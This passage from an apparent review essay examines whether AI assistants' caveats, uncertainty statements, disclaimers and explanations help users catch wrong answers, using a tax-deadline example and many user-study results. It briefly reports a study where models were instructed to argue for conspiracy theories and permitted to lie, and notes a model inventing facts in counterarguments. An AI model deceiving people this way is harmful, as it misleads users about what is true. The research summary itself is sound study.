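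Memory of earlier conversations is more specific, but it can be wrong or out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes assistants that keep using an old profile after the user has updated it, or apply one person's details to somebody else. A user who has moved from Ohio to Ontario could get the American tax deadline, and so could a user in Ohio who asks when their mother's Canadian return is due.

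An assistant can also fill in details that the user never gave. *ColaBench* (2026) examines 48 failed answers from a system with memory, in which unsupported personal assumptions were the most common type of error. One user had confirmed taking a prescription pain medicine. The system recorded it as an opioid, then gave advice for people who take opioids.

Assistants with memory also tend to use it where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four memory systems on questions that penalize forced or excessive use of personal facts. Scores were 26% to 61% lower than for the same models without memory. The systems often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, and the models paid more attention to those memories than to the question.

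For the tax question, the remembered country is clearly relevant, but the assistant should still state it. Suppose the stored country is wrong for 2% of users. If the assistant uses it without saying so, users lose an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes, more than twice what they would lose if it asked everyone. If it replies "Since you file in the US, 15 April" and everyone reads the condition, the average loss falls to 0.06 minutes.

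## Which caveats and statements of uncertainty change what people do

If an assistant tells a user who has moved to Ontario, "Since you file in the US, 15 April", the stated assumption protects the user only if they notice it and act on it. The same is true of any warning. An assistant could add three cautious sentences to the tax date, and the reader would have to respond to each one differently.

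A caveat that a tax filing extension doesn't extend the payment deadline gives people who get an extension a reason to pay in April. An uncertainty statement such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's 15 April" gives everyone a reason to look the date up. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" gives people no more reason to check this reply than any other.

Studies often group caveats that give the reader something to do with caveats that don't. For example, in *But it sounded confident*, a survey about medical advice from chatbots, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) counted both "Please consult a healthcare provider" and "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" as disclaimers.

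### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiment on uncertainty statements. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick web search wouldn't settle. Most participants also saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as answers from a fictional AI search engine. Everyone could use other sources.

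One group saw replies that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In a second group, half the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". A fourth group had no AI. The AI was right on four of the eight questions, and hedges were assigned at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones.

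| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

\* Significantly different from the group with no hedges.

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less, trust its answers less and get more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggests that the gain came from people rejecting wrong answers. But people still relied on the AI too much. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 65% of the time, while people who saw unhedged replies were right 33% of the time. Even when a wrong reply began with "I'm not sure", participants agreed with it 48% of the time.

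Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording is less certain than the table suggests, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the reply it was attached to, reducing agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance.

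First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged replies. Participants who saw hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, versus 3.25 without hedges), which fits human raters' preference for confident-sounding answers.

The hedges were also tested in unusually favourable conditions. They were added at random, but the AI was wrong half the time, so it helped participants to be more suspicious of every answer. A first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the answer was right. If those rates held elsewhere, random first-person hedging would make people less accurate overall with any assistant that was wrong less than about 26% of the time. The threshold for the impersonal hedge is about 43%. Both thresholds are rough because they come from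 small subgroups, but most people who ask for a tax date are using an assistant that is wrong far less often than that.

### Weaker wording, and numbers

The level of confidence an answer expresses strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose between accepting a model's answer to a trivia question and looking it up themselves. Only 4% relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence, got 68%, the same as "I'm fairly sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is certainly not.

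People can miss a milder hedge. Denecke and Gabarron had 115 people rate 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Some replies were worded tentatively, like "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." Among the medically accurate replies, the tentative ones averaged 5.3 out of 7 for sounding confident, and the confidently worded ones averaged 5.4. The replies also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of tone. But it suggests that a "probably" in the middle of a fluent reply has much less effect than an "I'm not sure" at the start.

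An assistant can state its confidence as a percentage, which is more precise than "fairly sure". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before large language models in which showing people a percentage improved their performance and helped them judge when to trust a system. It also notes that people find these percentages hard to interpret and act on, and that it is still unclear how percentages, labels and ordinary words compare in chatbots.

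More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because they read the unmarked words as safe. Bo and colleagues found the opposite when they highlighted a model's low-probability words. In the 2026 experiment, a single uncertainty cue for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Cues on relations within the answer did too, but they also led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Participants seem to have treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

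An assistant can easily give a confidence figure when asked, but *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) indicates that the figure reflects how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

### Why a hedge on every answer can't help

A common objection to hedging is that an assistant that hedges everything tells its readers nothing. The usual reply is that an assistant should hedge more often on answers that are more likely to be wrong.

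Suppose 1,000 people ask for a tax date and 50 get a wrong one. As before, a wrong date wastes 60 minutes of the reader's time. Looking up the date takes 5 minutes and always reveals whether the answer was wrong. Readers check every answer that has a hedge and accept the rest.

| When the assistant hedges | Wrong answers with a hedge | Wrong answers without one | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
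| Never | – | 50 of 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Always | 50 of 1,000 | – | 5,000 |
| On 100 answers picked at random | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 3,200 |
| On the 100 answers it has most reason to doubt | 40 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 1,100 |

Hedging every answer is the worst policy if readers take the hedges seriously. If they ignore them, they lose the same 3,000 minutes as with no hedges. Either way, a hedged answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the same as before the reader saw the hedge. Random hedges are no better, because hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong. Only the last policy gives people a reason to check some answers and not others. Even if half of the readers ignore the hedges, it still saves time, with a total of 2,050 minutes.

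Researchers call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with "90% sure" are correct. To help people find mistakes, the confidence also has to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. An assistant that added "I'm 95% sure" to all 1,000 dates would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the number to find the 50 mistakes.

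A newcomer can still learn from a blanket warning that the assistant makes mistakes, though they need to learn this only once. If 10% of the dates were wrong, checking all of them would take 5,000 minutes and save 6,000, so the warning would help a reader who had assumed the assistant was always right.

Medical disclaimers sometimes don't indicate which answers are riskier. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether, across ten fictional eye emergencies, the cases that drew more disclaimers also drew more potentially harmful answers. DeepSeek R1's replies showed almost no correlation, so a patient who took a disclaimer as a sign of a risky answer would have been misled.

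### What standing disclaimers do

Most experiments have found that general disclaimers do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In one experiment it describes, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took its advice.

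*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested a similar warning on people who had just read a misleading article about trickle-down economics. Participants then rated their agreement with claims such as that cutting taxes for corporations and high earners would benefit all of society. According to the review, warnings about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly weaken the misinformation's influence.

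Disclaimers can make a text seem more credible. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-generated scientific information. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but a notice about the AI's limitations raised credibility ratings, as did one about its strengths. A source that admits its faults may seem more honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found some support for this in respondents' comments. One wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

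The one clear exception is a fixed reminder to verify the advice, which was the only measure Bo and colleagues tested that significantly improved appropriate reliance. It helped with the logic questions but not the jars of beans. People could verify the advice on a logic question by working through the logic again, which isn't possible with the number of beans in a photograph.

Warnings that name a specific action seem to work better. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants medication questions. The assistants gave advice that would have been harmful if followed, but some replies ended with a warning not to act on it without first talking to a physician. People who heard the warning were much more likely to say they would contact a health professional. They said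 this moments after the assistant had suggested it, so their actual behavior could differ a lot from their stated intention.

Telling people where an assistant tends to fail also looks promising. The review describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which this information helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For taxes, this might mean telling users that the assistant often confuses filing and payment deadlines. That warning is more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because the reader knows which sentence to check.

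Companies may want a general disclaimer for legal reasons whether or not it helps readers, but according to the review, it offers limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Whether people stop reading warnings

People would presumably stop noticing a warning they have seen hundreds of times. Bickmore and colleagues cite research which found that people become annoyed by spoken warnings and ignore them if they come too often, especially when they are false alarms. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a disclaimer under every reply is a false alarm 19 times out of 20.

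There is, however, very little direct evidence about AI disclaimers. Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness" because people who saw a warning at the top of a text about AI rated its influence on them at 3.11 out of 5, slightly below the 3.12 from people who saw no warning. A difference of 0.01 is too small to support any conclusion, and the survey did not test repetition. People who saw no warning still gave its influence a middling score, which makes such ratings hard to trust.

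Experiments on uncertainty statements don't settle how people respond to repeated warnings either. Kim and colleagues' participants saw four hedges in about 20 minutes, and the researchers warn that people might respond differently over repeated sessions. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), which is about assistants that give directions, also leaves open how often to warn people. Designers have good reason to expect fatigue, but they don't know how quickly it sets in or whether changing the wording would reverse it.

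### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

Many models stopped giving disclaimers while researchers were still testing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured this with 500 medical questions based on common web searches and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. In early 2025 they tested each item three times on models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

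The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its replies to the questions. The rate was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. For images, the paper reports that the rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The decline in disclaimers is convincing, but some of the averages are less certain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure for images is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for each model, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 27% of its replies about mammograms, 69% about X-rays and 26% about skin. Averaging the four models from that year gives about 10%. The best evidence of a real decline comes from one model family, GPT-4o, whose rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November.

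Sharma and colleagues see this as a loss of protection because people may mistake a fluent reply for advice that a clinician has approved. They want every medical reply to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Some of the old disclaimers did reflect seriousness. Models added them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones, and GPT-4 Turbo added one for 52% of the mammograms that looked most like cancer.

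Developers may instead have removed text that nobody used. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer on 81% of its replies about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots' disclaimers depended more on software changes than on the patient's complaint. Patients can't learn much from a warning that appears or disappears because the software changed.

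The count also left out any reply that only told the user to see a doctor. That advice is often more useful than "I am an AI", and it remained common. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 replies, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. The advice was more pressing for more urgent cases, and 156 of the 160 replies to the most urgent queries plainly told the patient to get medical help. All the queries came from people with undiagnosed symptoms, so we would expect this advice more often than in replies to Sharma and colleagues' broader set of questions.

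Later studies show that disclaimers are still common in some settings. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a definition close to Sharma and colleagues' and found disclaimers in 60% to 97% of replies about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 83% of text replies about low back pain but only 28% of replies about images. The measured rate of medical disclaimers therefore depends as much on the questions and the definition as on the chatbots.

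For the sentence "I am not a doctor", the second reading is better supported. General disclaimers have had little effect in experiments, and models have kept most of the advice that patients could act on. But no one has measured what patients did before and after models dropped the disclaimers, and a model that also stops telling people to get a suspicious scan checked is leaving out useful advice.

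### A test for keeping or cutting a caveat

These results suggest testing a caveat by whether its content alone is enough to complete the sentence "A reader who … should … instead of …". The extension caveat passes because a reader who has an extension should pay in April instead of October. "Tax rules can be complicated" fails because it identifies no reader and no action. If the sentence can be completed but applies to hardly anyone who would ask the question, whether to include the caveat depends on the earlier comparison of benefit and reading time.

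The only action an uncertainty statement calls for is checking the answer, so it needs a different test. The assistant should include one when the chance of error is greater than the cost of checking divided by the cost of being wrong. For the tax date, that threshold is 5 ÷ 60, or one in 12. The assistant must also be able to leave the statement off most of its other answers, or readers will have no reason to treat the answers that include one differently.

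| Possible addition to "15 April" | Decision |
|---|---|
| "An extension gives you more time to file, not more time to pay." | Keep, unless the user has already filed or paid |
| "Tax rules can be complicated, so consult a professional." | Cut, or name who needs one and why |
| "I'm 95% sure." | Cut, since a 5% chance of error is below one in 12 |
| "I couldn't confirm this year's date, so check the IRS page." | Keep if the failed search makes an error likelier than one in 12 |
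| "AI can make mistakes." | Cut from the reply, and tell new users once where the assistant tends to go wrong |

The threshold for checking is lower when the stakes are higher. If a wrong date would waste ten hours of someone's time instead of one, checking would be worthwhile at any chance of error above one in 120, and "I'm 95% sure" would be a good reason to look the date up.

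## Whether explanations and longer answers help people spot errors

An explanation might let readers check an answer on the spot, whereas a hedge leaves them to check it elsewhere. Suppose someone whose tax year ends on 30 June asks when their return is due, and the assistant wrongly replies "15 September". The date alone gives them nothing to examine. If the assistant adds that returns are due on the 15th of the fourth month after the tax year ends, they can count the months and see that the date should be 15 October.

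Reasons may persuade people whether or not they are sound, so more readers might accept "15 September" with an explanation than without one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes. Unlike an ordinary assistant, these models were allowed to lie, but an ordinary assistant's unintentional errors can be just as fluent.

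### Reasons for right and wrong answers

An early experiment found that a language model's explanations helped people judge claims overall but misled them when the explanations were wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, in five groups, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Those with no help were right 59% of the time, and those who read an explanation by GPT-3.5 were right 74% of the time. People who read Wikipedia passages instead did about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim rather than one. When GPT-3.5's explanation reached the wrong verdict, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help with the same claims.

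The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. It also can't show how much the reasons added, because the unaided group saw neither a verdict nor reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that can. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the "I'm not sure" experiment, first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

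The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19. People who avoided a wrong answer had often checked a source. One participant found that ChatGPT had used the wrong size for a Go board. Others became suspicious of contradictions in ChatGPT's output, such as the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice.

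The researchers then tested these features in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's.

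| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though most participants never opened a link. These sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. When shown only an answer, people agreed more often if it was wrong than if it was right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer sounded more plausible.

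Participants did not seem to notice which explanations were bad. When Theta gave no sources, they rated its justifications at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation.

Even so, explanations raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by less than 5 when it was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, people would get more answers right with explanations whenever the assistant was right more than about 30% of the time. But accepting more of an accurate assistant's answers doesn't make people better at catching its mistakes.

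Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 high school graduates judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from 53% to 58%. Showing the model's full reasoning had much the same effect, with participants accepting 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones.

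The paper calls such explanations persuasive but not informative. Its evidence for harm is weaker than this description suggests. Each group had 25 people, so a five-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. Still, neither this experiment nor Kim and colleagues' gives any sign that one-sided reasons helped people reject wrong answers.

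### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did reveal the error, because they contradicted the answer they supported. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

Even when the explanation contradicted the wrong answer, participants agreed with the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent with it. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

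Contradictions were also the main clue for Si and colleagues' participants. When people who saw only an explanation correctly rejected it, 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then listed facts that confirmed it. One participant wrote that the explanation seemed to support the claim.

A better model probably produces fewer contradictions. That makes its answers more reliable, but it also removes the clue that readers have used most to spot errors. The remaining mistakes will tend to come with consistent explanations.

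### Whether longer explanations help

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of an explanation while keeping the answer the same. In this part of the study, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had 64 to 115.

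People were more confident in the answer when it came with a short explanation, and more confident still with a long one, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone guessing. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be chance.

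The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers did better on the same measure, scoring 75% to 78%. The explanations didn't convey this information to readers, although wording that matched the model's confidence did improve their judgement.

The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are old, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. When people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Longer explanations might be more useful to experts, although participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers.

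A more recent experiment seems to point to an ideal length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 questions based on a standard test of critical thinking. Each question came with a reply from GPT-5 that gave its reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion. Participants judged whether each reply was correct. Eight replies were correct, and seven contained a planted error. The replies were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers split them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals.

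| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply was wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Reply was right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

People caught the most errors in replies of medium length, but this doesn't show that length was the reason. The uncertainty intervals for wrong replies overlap, and they may be too narrow because the statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but apparently not for some participants being better judges.

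The study also had only seven wrong replies across three lengths, an average of just over two per length. Suppose three were of medium length, and 90% of people caught an obvious error in one of them, while 36% caught the error in each of the other two. The average would be 54%, even if length had no effect. The researchers never showed the same reply at different lengths, so the medium replies may have had errors that were easier to see.

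Even the best result isn't impressive, since a person who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The errors were also unusual because the researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so every wrong reply contradicted itself. Some participants noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Yet across the three lengths, people caught fewer than half of these errors. When a model gets a rule wrong, its conclusion usually follows from its reasoning, and this experiment can't show how length affects the chance that a reader will notice that kind of error.

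Steyvers and colleagues' result gives designers a reason not to lengthen an answer just to make it look better supported, but neither study gives them a good reason to aim for a particular word count.

### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations may fail to help people spot errors because checking them is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. A person can accept the answer with no effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. They will check only if the benefit seems worth the effort, so an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

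The researchers tested this with 731 people in five experiments. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, drawing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people accepted wrong suggestions less often when the route was drawn. In those mazes, checking the drawn line for walls was much easier than solving the maze.

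The same route in words ("left, up, right…") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace every step themselves. A version that turned the line blue after it crossed a wall reduced overreliance to zero, though only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This account could explain some earlier failures. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, so it isn't surprising that people just accepted the AI's answer.

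The tax example shows how a cheap check can change a reader's decision. With the earlier figures, 5% of the dates are wrong, a wrong one costs 60 minutes, and looking up every date, at 5 minutes each, isn't worth the time. But if the assistant lists the months it counted, checking them might take half a minute. A reader who finds a mistake then spends 5 minutes looking up the date and saves the other 55. Counting is worthwhile if it reveals a share *d* of the wrong dates such that

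0.05 × *d* × 55 > 0.5

which means about 18% or more.

Real explanations are harder to check than a line through a maze. The line contained everything needed to judge the answer, and it always showed the mistake. A language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it may not show the actual mistake. Turning the line blue also required information about where the route went wrong, and an assistant with that information could correct its answer. Separate software can sometimes find the mistake, for example by recounting the months, but it can't do this for most questions.

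*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on tasks closer to ordinary questions and found that some of them helped. In one experiment, 80 people in four groups answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with advice from GPT-5, which was right on six out of ten. People who saw only GPT-5's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones, and found the correct answer 27.5% of the time when GPT-5 was wrong. Among people who also saw an explanation, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%.

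The explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In an experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 49%, but made people more confident. In another experiment, people who saw a written explanation corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes. That was the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

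This may be because some explanations take more effort to check than others. A reader can check an explanation of a logic question against the question itself, sentence by sentence, but has to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes, as with the written directions for the maze.

The result for logic questions needs repeating with more people, since each group had only 20. The paper also gives identical test statistics for error correction and for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. Explanations written by experts helped less than GPT-5's, so something besides the presence of checkable reasons must have mattered.

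A reader also needs something to check the explanation against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

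### Making the case against the answer

An assistant can argue both for and against its answer. Si and colleagues showed one group a paragraph on why each claim was true next to a paragraph on why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Some of the opposing arguments were convincing because GPT-3.5 had made up facts to support them. For instance, its argument for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked him third in all-time wins, when he was fifth.

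Palod and colleagues got a similar result with newer models. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only arguments for it (47% instead of 58%), but also fewer right ones (68% instead of 75%). They did better on both counts than people who saw no explanation, although the groups were again small.

By the figures from either experiment, arguing both sides produces more correct judgements than arguing one side if the assistant is right less than about 60% of the time, and fewer if it is right more often. Most assistants are right far more often than that about tax dates.

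But someone who doubts a correct date loses only 5 minutes looking it up, while someone who doubts a wrong one saves 55. Given those times, arguing both sides saves time overall until the assistant's accuracy reaches about 94%. At 90% accuracy, though, it saves only 18 to 32 seconds per reader, and reading a paragraph of opposing arguments could easily take that long.

A single phrase takes much less time. Suppose a taxpayer asks, "I have an extension. When do I have to pay?", and the assistant wrongly replies, "15 October, because your extension gives you six more months." If it had replied, "15 October, unless your extension covers only filing," the answer would still be wrong, but the reader would know which fact to look up. Such an exception works best when it names the step where the answer is most likely to be wrong.

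### Where a reader can see the mistake

The taxpayer whose year ends on 30 June might get the wrong date with any of these explanations.

| Reply | Where the error shows |
|---|---|
| "15 September. The IRS sets your deadline by your own tax year, so that everyone gets the same amount of time to prepare an accurate return." | Nowhere |
| "15 September. The return is due on the 15th of the fourth month after the year ends: June, July, August, September." | In the list of months, which should start with July |
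| "15 September. The return is due on the 15th of the third month after the year ends. If your year ended in December, it would be due on 15 March." | In the example, because the usual date is 15 April |

The replies are similar in length, at 21 to 30 words, but the first gives the reader no way to find the mistake, because its reasons would support 15 October just as well. One way to test an explanation is to replace the answer with a different one and see whether the reasons still fit. If they do, they can make the answer more convincing but can't reveal that it is wrong.

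The second and third replies expose different mistakes. Short steps reveal a slip in the working, such as counting June as a month after June, but not a false rule. If the assistant believed that the deadline fell in the third month and listed "July, August, September", every step would follow from that rule. An example can reveal the false rule by applying it to a case the reader already knows, so it wouldn't help someone who had never heard of the April deadline.

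None of the experiments described here tested worked examples like this one, so the idea that they help people spot errors is a reasonable guess based on how people use contradictions. People may also overlook such clues. Across the three questions where Theta's explanation contradicted its wrong answer, participants still agreed with the answer most of the time. The example about December would probably work better if the assistant put the known date beside it, but the assistant might then notice the conflict and correct its own answer.

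Even a good explanation may not make a simple answer easier to check. If a reader asks when their tax return is due and doubts the answer "15 April", the assistant could explain that returns are due on the 15th day of the fourth month after the tax year ends. But the reader would then have to look up that rule, and looking up the date takes no longer. A link to the IRS page is therefore more useful than the explanation.

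## What people check and learn when the assistant answers for them

If an assistant gives the wrong tax deadline, a link to the IRS page can correct it only if the reader opens the link. Before chatbots, someone who wanted the date usually had to open a page, and might have noticed there that an extension to file doesn't extend the time to pay. An assistant that gives the date directly saves people that reading, but they also miss what they would have learned from it.

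How much this matters depends on what the person wanted. Someone with a tax return to file usually wants the date, and doesn't need the rule behind it as long as the date is right. Their risk is missing a mistake. A trainee bookkeeper who asks the same question may want to learn to work out the next client's deadline without help, and can lose out even when the answer is correct if they don't learn the rule.

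### Search pages that answer the question

Jimmy Lin and colleagues reported in *What Makes a Good Answer?* (2003) that people preferred to see an answer inside its paragraph rather than on its own. Search engines later began to show a short passage above their links, so people often didn't need to open a page. Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein describe the result in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) as a choice between convenience and diligence. They argue that people seem to prefer direct answers, but that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear.

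Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, used eye tracking and click records to see what people stop reading. Thirty people each looked for answers to 20 questions, such as what the largest cities in Australia are. Six of them saw ten ordinary search results. Another twelve saw the same results below a passage of about 50 words, which answered the question half the time and was merely on the same topic the other half. (The remaining twelve could flick through five passages.)

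| Average per question | No passage | Useful passage | Useless passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the results page | 19 seconds | 32 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time on linked pages | 85 seconds | 55 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Results opened | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Left without opening any | 2% | 14% | 5% |

People who saw a passage that didn't answer the question still spent about 24 seconds less reading the linked pages than people who saw no passage. Only six people saw the results without a passage, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

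The comparison between useful and useless passages is firmer, because the same twelve people saw both. They were more likely to open a page when the passage was useless, so they noticed at least some of the bad passages. These were fairly easy to notice, since a passage about Medicare fraud plainly doesn't explain how Medicare differs from Medicaid. A wrong date would be harder to notice, because "15 September" looks just as much like an answer as "15 October".

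### Faster decisions and missed errors

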